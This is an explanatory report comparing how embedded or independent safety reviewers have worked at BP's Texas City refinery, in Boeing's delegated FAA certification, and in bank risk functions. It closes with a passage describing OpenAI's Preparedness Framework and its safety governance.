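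Outside pressure increased at the same time. BP pleaded guilty to criminal charges over the blowout, and the settlement required an independent process safety monitor. Under that scrutiny, BP would probably have become more careful however it was organised. The industry was also adopting new definitions of a serious process safety event, so older and newer counts might not measure the same thing.

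Better oversight might even make the number of recorded incidents rise. The unit that exploded at Texas City had eight earlier incidents involving the same venting system. Three appeared in none of BP's databases, and the refinery investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. If a specialist with an independent boss had made sure staff recorded all eight, the refinery would have looked more dangerous just as it began to deal with the problem.

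A more useful test would compare units that received embedded specialists early with similar units that received them later, on overdue inspections, faulty alarms and startups without a completed review. A researcher could also count how often specialists stopped work and how often managers got those decisions reversed.

Individual accidents can at least show which lessons had not lasted. In 2022 a release of naphtha, a flammable liquid, caused a fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, one of the five refineries the Baker panel had examined. In a digest marking 20 years since the Texas City disaster, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2025) repeated a lesson from its report on the Toledo fire, that companies need systems to share what they learn from accidents and prevent recurring failures such as the overflow of a vessel, which had also started the 2005 disaster.

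### Hopkins's argument that structure creates culture

Companies often respond to an accident by trying to improve their safety culture. Hopkins, in *Why 'safety cultures' don't work*, argues that campaigns to change front-line workers' attitudes usually disappoint. He thinks of culture as the way people in an organisation habitually do things. Those habits depend on what senior managers measure, pay for and attend to, which depends on the company's structure, including its incentives and reporting lines. Understanding Society's *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018) summarises his central point as the need to start by changing routine behaviour rather than thought.

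Texas City is an example of what he objects to. In 2004 the refinery greatly expanded a programme in which staff watched each other work and gave feedback on unsafe acts. They recorded 48,000 observations that year, but these rarely covered process safety or what managers were doing, and more leaks occurred while the programme was running.

Hopkins argues in *Organising for Safety* that major risks should be controlled centrally, because decentralised companies let production and profit come first. He has told Safety Solutions, a trade publication, that companies need a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive and has the power to dictate how things are done. Specialists in the business units could then turn to someone senior who is not responsible for the unit's output. British safety regulators had reached a related view of BP before Texas City. After three serious incidents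 at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, they concluded that decentralised management had prevented a consistent strategy for avoiding major accidents.

The history of Texas City before BP complicates this argument. Amoco had the kind of central process safety group that Hopkins would recommend, and its standards called for connecting the vent system to a flare whenever the refinery made a major change to that system. In 1997 Amoco replaced the drum and stack with identical equipment and did not add a flare. The refinery's fixed costs fell by 52% between 1992 and 1999, and by about 23% in 1999 alone, so most of the reduction came under Amoco. Amoco's central specialists evidently could not prevent the cuts or the replacement of the stack.

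The Baker panel's survey allows a rough comparison of five refineries under the same corporate structure. The table shows the percentage of operators at each refinery who disagreed that the culture encouraged raising process safety concerns, and the percentage who disagreed that they could challenge refinery management on process safety without fear of the consequences.

| Refinery | Owner before the mergers | Not encouraged to raise concerns | Afraid to challenge management |
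|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point | ARCO | 1% | 14% |
| Carson | ARCO | 8% | 21% |
| Whiting | Amoco | 9% | 16% |
| Texas City | Amoco | 23% | 43% |
| Toledo | BP | 30% | 52% |

Some of the evidence is consistent with Hopkins's argument. Amoco and ARCO had both centralised safety before BP took them over, and Toledo, which BP had run all along, did worst. Cherry Point and Carson had good cultures before BP arrived, and these may have survived the change of structure for a while. But workers at Texas City and Whiting gave very different answers, although both refineries came from the same company. Many workers at Whiting also said they felt freer to report problems in 2006 than before the merger, when safety was more centralised. The survey covered only five refineries, and one had an explosion shortly beforehand, so local managers could easily have mattered as much as the company's structure.

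There is also a reasonable case for leaving responsibility for safety with the business units. The people running a plant know it best, and outside checking can make them careless, as critics of the three lines model complain. Head office can also be a burden. Baker and colleagues found that BP's corporate managers had sent refineries so many well-meant initiatives that staff could not keep up, which may have made process safety worse.

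Local autonomy sometimes protected workers from head office. When BP demanded the 25% cost cut in 1999, the leader of one of its other refineries thought it unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to make the full cut. BP decentralised safety much more than money. London set financial targets and watched them closely, but left each refinery to decide how to meet them safely. Hopkins's case is strongest against this combination. If head office can order a cut, someone there with comparable standing needs to know how it will affect the refinery's pipes.

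## Boeing: embedded engineers who certify for the regulator

Some Boeing engineers get their authority from the US government, whereas BP's safety specialists got their authority to intervene from the chief executive, who could revoke it. The engineers work for Boeing, often beside the people whose designs they check, but US law lets them decide on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) whether an aircraft meets the safety rules. In principle, this gives an embedded safety team a veto. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and raised doubts about how freely the engineers could use that veto.

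### How delegated certification works

Congress first allowed federal officials to delegate this kind of work in the 1920s. For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers, but a 2005 rule lets it instead authorise a whole company, which picks employees for a certification unit. Boeing received this authority in 2009. Its unit has more than 1,000 members, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024.

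When Boeing wants to add a function to an aircraft's flight controls, its design engineers plan how to show that it meets the FAA's rules, run the tests and write up the results. A designee, a Boeing employee who acts for the FAA, reviews the plan, may watch the tests, and decides whether the results show compliance. If they don't, the designee can refuse approval until the engineers change the design or produce better evidence. The FAA audits the designees' unit and keeps some decisions for itself. Once the whole design complies, the FAA issues a type certificate. Other designees inspect aircraft in the factory, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate.

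The law requires designees to act independently of Boeing while they do this work. But before 2019, Boeing chose and paid them, and its managers decided their appraisals and promotions. Those managers often worked in the same part of the company as the design under review. The head of the unit was also the vice president for safety, security and compliance in Boeing's commercial aircraft business.

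The FAA knew this arrangement could go wrong. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, mostly about known problems that the company had been slow to fix or report. It also found that some designees were representing Boeing's interests instead of the FAA's. To settle, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the people in the unit's top two posts would not advocate for the company.

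There is still a good case for using Boeing's own engineers. According to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, the FAA has about 400 certification engineers and has usually assigned fewer than 100 of them to Boeing, which employs at least 40,000 engineers. The FAA could hire more engineers, but they would still lack the designees' daily contact with the design team.

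### What Boeing's survey measured

In November 2016, at the height of work on certifying the MAX, Boeing surveyed its designees about pressure. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, includes results that a whistleblower gave to Congress. Thirty-nine per cent of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure". DeFazio and Larsen, the congressmen who led the investigation, told colleagues that 29% were also concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

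The survey measured what designees felt, and DeFazio and Larsen more cautiously wrote that 39% "perceived" undue pressure. A designee could feel pressed by a manager's impatient e-mails and still refuse to approve a test report, so the figure does not measure how many gave in. The committee also investigated only Boeing, so there is no comparison with designees at other manufacturers. Still, Boeing had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem in its own survey, and it had the results almost two years before the first crash.

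A designee who resisted Boeing could not count on support from the FAA either. In a draft survey from early 2020, 56% of staff in the FAA's certification service thought outside influence on the agency was excessive and affecting safety. The House Transportation Committee found that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. The 2024 panel heard that Boeing and FAA managers had made agreements overruling designees and the FAA's oversight team without consulting them.

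### A test result that the FAA did not see

The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled in some situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes, a false reading from this sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots lost control.

Boeing had evidence that pilots might not respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in time. In a flight simulator, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to one, and described the situation as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will react within four seconds. Boeing kept the result from the FAA, as Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* recounts. Boeing also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots'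 manual, arguing that the software would operate only far outside normal flight, but it activated within the normal range on both flights that crashed.

Boeing's own test had exposed the danger, but the company went ahead with a system that still depended on one sensor. The test result did not reach the FAA, which could have withheld the type certificate.

Similarly, the committee found that in several cases designees knew of important safety problems with the MAX and did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. Some raised problems within the company. Business Jet Traveler reports that one designee did so in 2016 without telling the FAA, and that Boeing then did not change the design adequately.

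A duty to tell the regulator about rejected concerns, like the one British nuclear operators have, would have addressed this failure directly, but it might not have been enough. After batteries on the 787 caught fire in 2013, investigators concluded that Boeing's safety assessment had ignored the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had reviewed the assessment without noticing the omission.

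A stronger veto for designees might not have stopped MCAS. A designee decides whether a design complies with the rules, and both Boeing and the FAA later suggested that the MAX had complied. If they were right, even an honest designee with no fear of managers might have approved it. The Navy found a similar gap in its rules when it first had to certify computer-controlled submarines.

### New reporting lines and a new law

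In 2019 Boeing's board created a permanent committee on aerospace safety. The company moved all its engineers into a single reporting line under the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. It also set up a product safety organisation whose leader reported to both the chief engineer and the board committee. In 2021 it appointed a chief aerospace safety officer and separated the administration of the certification unit from the design engineers and business units. A year later it added an ombudsperson to advise designees who had concerns about their work.

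These changes put more distance between designees and the managers responsible for delivering aircraft on time. But the certification unit is part of the safety officer's department, and the safety officer reports to the chief engineer, who also manages the aircraft designers. Certification and design therefore answer to the same person, one level below the chief executive. Naval Reactors also puts one person in charge of engineering and safety, but its director does not face commercial pressure to sell submarines.

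The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in 2020, made it unlawful for supervisors at companies that make large airliners to interfere with a designee's work. It also barred those companies from stopping designees from talking to the FAA. The 737 MAX 10, certified in October 2026, is the first airliner to go through the law's full requirements, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). The FAA required an improved version of the sensor that had given MCAS false readings.

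### What the expert panel found

Section 103 of the 2020 law also required the expert panel's review, which began in March 2023. Its members included specialists from NASA and the FAA. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, examined seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and interviewed more than 250 Boeing and FAA employees for at least an hour each.

The panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them. Managers could still punish designees through their pay or their ranking for furloughs. Some designees said that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not asked for. An engineer's company supervisor, who controlled pay and career prospects, also took part in the annual audit of that engineer's certification work.

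Boeing's reporting lines had changed less in practice than on its organisation chart. Some engineering designees had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones. The panel described the change as "on paper", and the written procedures still referred to the old structure. Designees outside Boeing's main factories in Washington state felt less supported by the unit's management.

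The protections also made some designees and design engineers hesitant to discuss compliance with each other, because people could mistake a heated technical argument for interference. If this is common, Boeing is losing part of the benefit of embedding, since designees learn about problems partly through such arguments. The panel recommended clarifying that designees may mentor design engineers and help them prepare their evidence. It also warned that experienced designees were leaving without being replaced, which weakens the argument that Boeing's staff know best.

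Executive pay had changed only a little. Product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual bonuses for 2022, a smaller share than BP gave safety at Texas City before the explosion.

The panel's evidence has limits. The panel did not say how many designees described retaliation. Boeing arranged the logistics of the interviews with its staff, some of whom said that the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the report. The panel also asked Boeing for measurements of whether its changes to the certification unit were working, but the company provided none, so the panel could not tell how much difference the changes had made. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), including 44 addressed to Boeing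 alone.

A later penalty supports the panel's concern about interference. Between September 2023 and February 2024, a Boeing employee outside the certification unit pressed a designee to approve a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the designee had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The FAA also found hundreds of quality violations at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, and a supplier's factory in Kansas. It proposed the legal maximum fine of $3.1 million for the pressure and the violations together, and Boeing paid it in January 2026, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026). A fine of that size is unlikely to matter much to Boeing, but the episode shows that at least one designee was willing to call an aircraft non-compliant when it was due for delivery.

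### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that workers had removed the plug's four retaining bolts during a repair while Boeing was assembling the aircraft, and that nobody put them back.

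Nobody had properly recorded the work either, so Boeing's quality inspectors did not know they needed to check the plug (ConsumerAffairs, *NTSB finds Boeing failures caused door plug blowout on 737 Max 9*). This was a failure of detection. Even a strict rule about recording such work, like SUBSAFE's, helps only if people follow it. Inspectors who work from records can spot an unsigned form but may have no reason to look for one that nobody started.

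Greater independence would not have solved this. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in November 2019, and FAA inspectors were still issuing them when Boeing finished the Alaska aircraft. So an FAA inspector with no financial tie to Boeing presumably cleared it for delivery with the bolts missing.

The accident only partly tests Boeing's reforms, because many of them concerned design and certification, and this was a production mistake. But Boeing had also promised a company-wide safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks before they cause an accident. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, judged this system inadequate over the two years before the blowout. The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* also criticised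 the lack of formal FAA oversight of the system, which was voluntary at the time. The 2024 panel had found that Boeing's staff distrusted the anonymity of its reporting portal and preferred to tell their managers about problems, and that those reports did not consistently reach the safety system.

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's Renton factory, told executives that schedule pressure and tired workers were putting quality at risk. Boeing did not slow production. After the first MAX crash, Pierson, by then retired, wrote to every member of the board, and none replied. The House Transportation Committee's staff found no evidence that the production problems he described had caused either crash. A board safety committee would have been an obvious recipient for his letter, though it could also have ignored him.

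The NTSB also blamed the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix repeated faults in its factories, according to WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols*. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* recommended that the FAA convene another independent panel to review safety culture in Boeing's commercial aircraft business.

### Alternating weeks

In August 2023, five months before the blowout, the FAA considered giving Boeing back the power to issue airworthiness certificates. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that officials had used no objective criteria. The number of problems found in 737 inspections had been rising, and the case for returning certification of the 787, which the FAA had taken over in 2022, was based on three inspections. The inspector general has since been examining how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers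 and their suppliers, as airliners.de reports in *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

The second attempt was more careful. From September 2025, Boeing's designees and the FAA's inspectors alternated weeks issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) announced that findings about production quality were comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. It let Boeing resume issuing all certificates for both models from 20 July 2026. FAA inspectors would still audit the factories, and could spend more time looking for risks earlier in production.

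This is one of the better comparisons between embedded and outside checkers, because the same factories built the aircraft for both. Similar findings from the two groups suggest that production was consistent, but they don't show how many defects each group missed, which matters more. Serious misses should be rare. Suppose the 737 factory completed 320 aircraft during the trial, half for each group, and Boeing's designees missed a serious defect in one aircraft in 250, twice the FAA's rate. There would still be a better than even chance that the designees missed no serious defects in their 160 aircraft.

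Boeing's managers also knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so they had an unusually strong reason not to interfere with the designees. To find out whether that restraint lasts, the FAA could reinspect randomly chosen aircraft after Boeing's designees approve them and before they are delivered. It could also record how often designees refuse approval when the company is behind on deliveries, and what happens to their pay and assignments afterwards.

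## Banks: measured effects of an independent risk function

Banks make thousands of similar lending decisions and record which borrowers stop paying, so researchers can estimate a reviewer's effect much more precisely than the FAA could when it compared its own inspectors with Boeing's. In one unusually convincing study, loans defaulted less than half as often when a separate risk department had to approve them. The evidence about whole banks is weaker. JPMorgan Chase lost $6.2 billion in 2012 even though it had risk managers, limits and models.

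### A veto over risky mortgages

Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, studied about 75,000 mortgage applications at a major European bank. An earlier draft, Berg (2014), describes how the bank handled them between February 2008 and September 2011.

A loan officer met the applicants and entered details such as their income, their debts and the property's value. Software then calculated a credit rating, from 1 (safest) to 12 (riskiest), and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the property's value). Loan officers could approve "green" applications on their own. "Yellow" applications, about 11% of the total, also needed a risk manager's approval. The bank automatically refused the few applicants with a rating of 9 or worse.

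The risk manager made the final decision on a yellow application, so the risk department (part of the second line in the three lines model) had a veto. Its staff all worked in one city and never spoke to the borrowers. They read the documents, questioned the loan officer by phone or e-mail, and usually decided within a day or two.

Loan officers earned more if they lent more. Risk managers received a fixed salary, and the bank blamed them if too many loans defaulted. This gave them a reason to refuse almost everything, but they were implicitly committed to accepting a certain share of applications, and in practice they accepted about 80%.

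In one case, a couple aged 45 with no savings and two expensive car loans wanted to buy an old house. The risk manager rejected the application because nobody had budgeted for the repairs the house needed. Another risk manager noticed that a loan officer had entered an applicant's rental income twice. But risk managers could be flexible. They approved a large loan to a young couple on fixed-term contracts after asking for their CVs, which suggested that both would easily find work again.

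### Comparing borrowers near a cutoff

The bank sent riskier applications for review, so the yellow loans would probably have done worse without it. Even with review, 3.18% of the yellow loans that the bank granted defaulted within two years, compared with 2.81% of the green ones.

Regression discontinuity can separate the effect of the review from the riskiness of the borrowers when an organisation uses a sharp cutoff to decide which cases get reviewed. Cases just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly alike, so a sudden jump in outcomes there is probably due to the review.

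Suppose a bank reviews every applicant with a credit score below 600. Among borrowers it does not review, 4% default at a score of 620 and 5% at 610, so extending the trend gives 6% at 600. Among reviewed borrowers, 5% default at 580 and 4% at 590, which gives 3% at 600. Review has therefore halved the default rate at the cutoff. A simple comparison of the two groups would miss this effect because both average 4.5%.

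The method fails if something else also changes at the cutoff, such as the interest rate, or if people can choose which side they land on. It also gives little evidence about cases far from the cutoff, so reviewing someone with a score of 750 might still be a waste of time.

Berg could use this method because the bank extended its reviews in May 2009. Until then, risk managers reviewed only loans for more than 100% of a property's value. Under the new rule, they also reviewed loans for 90–100% of the value if the applicant's rating was 6, 7 or 8, and some smaller loans to applicants rated 8. Bank staff told Berg they used the cutoff for nothing else. The table shows how many loans in the 90–100% band defaulted within two years.

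| Credit rating | February 2008 to April 2009 | May 2009 to September 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 5.26% | 3.42% |
| 5 | 9.36% | 4.36% |
| 6 | 14.15% | 2.54% (reviewed) |
| 7 | 17.44% | 3.46% (reviewed) |
| 8 | 15.97% | 4.84% (reviewed) |

Before the change, borrowers rated 6 defaulted much more often than borrowers rated 5. Afterwards they defaulted less often than borrowers rated 5, although they still looked riskier on paper. Using loans within two rating grades of the cutoff, Berg estimated that review reduced the odds of default by about two-thirds. This corresponds to a fall of about 2.8 percentage points from the 4.36% default rate at rating 5.

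Over the period covered by the table, the default rate at rating 5 roughly halved without any review, partly because the economy was recovering. If the rate at rating 6 had fallen in the same proportion, it would have been about 6.6% instead of 2.5%. Berg applied this approach, called difference in differences, to all 31,603 loans the bank granted and found that review cut the odds of default by about 60%.

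### How well the result holds up

The estimate near the cutoff uses only 4,013 loans, so it is fairly imprecise. Based on Berg's figures, the true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to nearly 90%. The comparison over time gives a narrower range of roughly 42% to 73%. The two methods have different weaknesses but give similar answers, which is reassuring.

Berg also tried narrower and wider ranges of ratings around the cutoff, and curved trends instead of straight ones. The estimated reduction in the odds of default stayed between 67% and 78%. For the comparison over time, he found that loans affected by the new rule had not already been improving faster than the others, and that their default rate dropped suddenly in May 2009.

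The most worrying possibility is that loan officers who expected a refusal gamed the rule by adjusting the applicant's details until the application turned green. If they did this with their weakest applicants, the green loans near the cutoff would get worse and review would look more useful than it was. The bank's system kept every version of the details, so Berg redid the analysis using the first. The estimated effect fell from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points and was now significant only at the 10% level.

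In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) found that loan officers at a bank widely manipulated ratings, and that low performers did so more towards the end of the year. The incentives that led to this manipulation reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. If a rule sends only risky cases to a reviewer, someone therefore needs to check how staff measure the risk.

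The bank in Berg's study introduced its stricter rule in a downturn, when mortgage defaults were very high. DeYoung (2014), in *Session on "Risk Management"*, asked whether the policy would be worthwhile in a boom, and what had happened to the bank's earnings, growth and staff turnover. A bank can always reduce defaults by lending less, so the fall in defaults alone does not show that the reviews were worth their cost.

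A rough calculation suggests that the rejections saved the bank money. If risk managers rejected 20% of applicants and this halved a default rate of 5%, the rejected applicants would have defaulted at a rate of 15% over two years, or 7.5% a year. The bank expected to recover about 69% of a typical yellow loan after a default, so it would have lost about 2.3% a year on the rejected loans, while earning a margin of only about 1%. The calculation ignores the risk managers' salaries, but the difference leaves some room to pay them.

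### Why the reviews worked

The same calculation implies that risk managers caught 60% of future defaulters while turning down only 20% of applicants, which would be impressive for people who never met the borrowers. They may have been that good, but loan officers may also have stopped sending applications they expected to be rejected.

Berg compares risk managers to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood. The advocate knew no more than anyone else but had a different job. In slides for a 2014 talk, Berg says the advocate's presence was enough to enforce good behaviour, so the Church rarely rejected candidates. If risk managers have a similar effect, a count of their rejections would greatly understate what they contribute.

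Berg also considered whether risk managers had more experience, or were less eager to please the bank's existing customers. If so, reviews should have helped more when the loan officer was inexperienced or the applicant already had an account. He found no clear sign of either pattern. These tests were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, but different incentives remain a plausible explanation.

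Other evidence suggests that checking people can make them less honest. Berg cites research by Brown, Schaller and colleagues, who found that small-business loan officers exaggerated their subjective assessments of borrowers when risk managers controlled their decisions. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts something similar, because the officer wants the loan approved and expects the reviewer to use bad news against it. Risk managers at the bank Berg studied could check payslips and property valuations, which probably limited the effect of any exaggeration.

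Berg compared reviewers who had a veto with no reviewers at all. He had no group of applications on which risk managers only advised and loan officers decided, so the study doesn't show whether advice is enough. Officers who earn more by lending more would probably have overruled many objections, but some might have listened, especially if they had to record their reasons. A bank could test this by giving loan officers the final say on a random sample of applications.

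### Risk officers at 72 American banks

The risk managers in Berg's study reviewed individual loans. A bank can also fail because it makes too many similar bets, and a chief risk officer is supposed to notice this. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013), Ellul and Yerramilli examined whether banks with stronger risk functions suffered smaller losses, using a sample of 72 listed US bank holding companies that together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007.

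The researchers read the companies' public filings and built a risk management index from six items. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether the officer is an executive officer, whether the officer is among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether at least one independent member has experience in banking or finance, and whether the committee meets more often than average.

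Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, combines the six items into one score for each year. It gives more weight to items that tend to be correlated with the others, so the researchers did not have to choose the weights themselves.

The index is a reasonable but rough measure of status. Companies had to publish pay only for their five best-paid executives, and the chief risk officer was in that group in 20.5% of cases. For the rest, Ellul and Yerramilli had to estimate the pay ratio from other executives' pay. They argue that this would make any real effect harder to find. The index also does not record whether a risk officer can stop a trade, so it cannot distinguish officers with a veto from well-paid officers who can only advise.

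The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits. A difference of one standard deviation in the index, a typical gap between banks, was associated with about 11% lower tail risk. For 1995 to 2010, the estimated reduction was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method. Even a 13% reduction would only shrink a 4.7% fall to about 4.1%.

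Well-run banks might score higher and lose less for reasons unrelated to the risk officer. Cautious directors, for example, may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans. The researchers found some support for this after the 1998 Russian financial crisis. Banks with large losses that year had weaker risk functions afterwards, and did not strengthen them more than other banks. This looks more like a lasting difference in attitude to risk than a response to danger.

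Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in other years to account for permanent differences between banks. Tail risk was still lower after years in which a bank had a stronger risk function. But a board that suddenly became more cautious might hire a better risk officer and sell risky assets at about the same time. The researchers therefore predicted each bank's index from changes between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size, which could not reflect a shift in attitude at that bank alone. The result held, but the test relies on the debatable assumption that changes at similar-sized banks predict a bank's later risk only through that bank's own controls. Ellul and Yerramilli think that strong controls and changing attitudes both matter, and that their effects are very difficult to separate.

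Two other results make it harder to credit the risk officers. Banks with a higher index before the crisis seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities during it, an obvious way for a risk officer to have protected them, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled more flexibly for bank size. When they split the index, the board committee's quality mostly explained the lower tail risk and smaller share of bad loans during the crisis, while the risk officer's relative pay went mainly with higher profits.

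Related studies found similar results. Ellul and Yerramilli cite Keys and colleagues (2009), who found that lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay had lower default rates on their mortgages. Berg cites Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), who linked certain arrangements for overseeing risk to better bank performance during the crisis. But these studies also compare banks that chose their own arrangements, so it remains unclear whether the arrangements caused the better results.

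### The London Whale

JPMorgan's loss came from its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare money. The office traded huge amounts of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Rivals called one of its traders the London Whale because his positions were so large.

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had its own risk managers, including Peter Weiland, its former head of market risk, who testified in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-96, Volume 1* (2013). In January 2013, a task force of JPMorgan's managers reported that some of the unit's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the unit's practices. A new chief risk officer had arrived in early 2012 and was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions. The unit's risk committee met infrequently.

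By 17 April 2012, the unit had been over one of the bank's risk limits for 71 days and was exceeding it by 1,074%, according to a bank e-mail cited in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, which summarises the Senate inquiry's report. The bank had therefore detected and reported the breach, but nobody with the power to stop the trading acted in time. The unit also had no limit on how much it could concentrate in one kind of investment.

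In early 2012 the unit also adopted a new model for value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on all but its worst days. The new model roughly halved the measured risk of the same trades. A risk committee had approved the model, but JPMorgan withdrew it in May, after the scandal broke. Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, later said that the bank had handled the model's approval and introduction poorly (International Business Times' *JP Morgan Earnings*).

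As late as mid-April, risk reports put the worst-case loss at a few hundred million dollars, according to CERF, an economic research centre in California. Yet the Senate inquiry found that another of the bank's risk measures had indicated a possible loss of $6.3 billion, close to the final figure. Managers who wanted to keep trading could rely on whichever measure was most reassuring. Staff at an oil company studied by Monteiro and colleagues similarly relied on the experts they found most reassuring.

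JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) called the unit's judgment, execution and escalation poor, and said that scrutiny had not kept up with its activities. The task force was not disinterested. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, pointed out that the task force's view of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, matched Dimon's earlier view of himself. But the bipartisan Senate inquiry also found that the traders had ignored limits, and went further by accusing the bank of hiding losses. It also criticised the bank's federal regulator for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades (Los Angeles Times, 2013).

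Placing risk managers in the trading unit may not explain the loss, since other banks have probably done the same without losing billions, and a central risk manager might also have accepted the new model. JPMorgan differed more clearly from Berg's bank in what happened when nobody made a decision. At Berg's bank, a yellow mortgage application could not proceed until a risk manager approved it, while at JPMorgan a trade that broke a limit went through and triggered an e-mail. The Navy's rule for submarines resembles the mortgage rule, since a submarine without a certificate stays out of service.

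### From mortgages to rare catastrophes

Berg could measure the effect of review because the bank he studied recorded about 900 defaults among the loans it granted. Rare catastrophes provide far less information. Even if the management reforms that the NRC considered after Three Mile Island had worked as well as it estimated, they would probably not have prevented a single core melt.

Ellul and Yerramilli's measure of tail risk doesn't solve this problem, because it uses the worst 5% of trading days for a bank's stock, which occur about 12 times a year. Banks have much more experience with such days than with losses like the London Whale, which can come from a combination of trades with no precedent in the past prices used to build a model.

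Frequent defaults also helped the bank decide which applications needed review. Default rates generally rose as its credit ratings worsened, so it could safely let most applications through without review. Organisations facing rare catastrophes often don't have a rating they can check against experience. NASA treated foam strikes as a maintenance matter, so a rule that sent only "dangerous" problems to an outside reviewer might well have missed them.

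A bank can also estimate what its mistakes cost, because it knows roughly what it loses on a default and earns from a good loan. It can absorb some bad loans and some wrong refusals, and a borrower it wrongly refuses can apply to another bank. When a refinery explodes, much of the harm falls on workers and neighbours who had no part in the decision. These differences strengthen the case for giving a refinery's safety reviewer a veto, but they also make the reviewer's job harder, because nobody can adjust the number of refusals by watching the results over the next two years.

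Berg's evidence about incentives is the most likely to carry over to safety oversight. His risk managers worked mainly from documents sent by the loan officers, yet their involvement led to much better loans. Refinery engineers also face colleagues who want to keep production going, and a reviewer who gains nothing from production would probably judge some evidence differently. How much difference this makes would depend on whether the evidence reveals the danger. A lender can usually learn a good deal from a payslip about whether someone can repay a mortgage, whereas Columbia's engineers had no photographs of the damaged wing.

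Organisations that run dangerous technology could still use Berg's method by studying smaller failures. If a company sends every plant modification above a certain cost to a central safety office, it could compare how many leaks, failed tests or emergency repairs follow modifications just above and just below that cutoff. It would have to check that managers were not splitting projects to stay below the cutoff, and choose failures that are related to the catastrophe it fears. BP had plenty of injury data at Texas City, but the injury figures improved while the refinery became more dangerous.

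## OpenAI: an advisory group, a board committee and safety teams merged into research

OpenAI gives its internal safety reviewers less power than Berg's bank gave its risk managers, who had to approve a risky mortgage before it could go ahead. A Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders reviews dangerous AI models and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. Since July 2026, OpenAI's safety teams have reported to a vice president responsible for both research and safety.

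### From test results to a launch decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure. OpenAI has been rewriting it since August 2026, but the April 2025 version appears to be the latest published. The framework covers capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks three: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability to speed up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" makes an existing danger considerably worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development.

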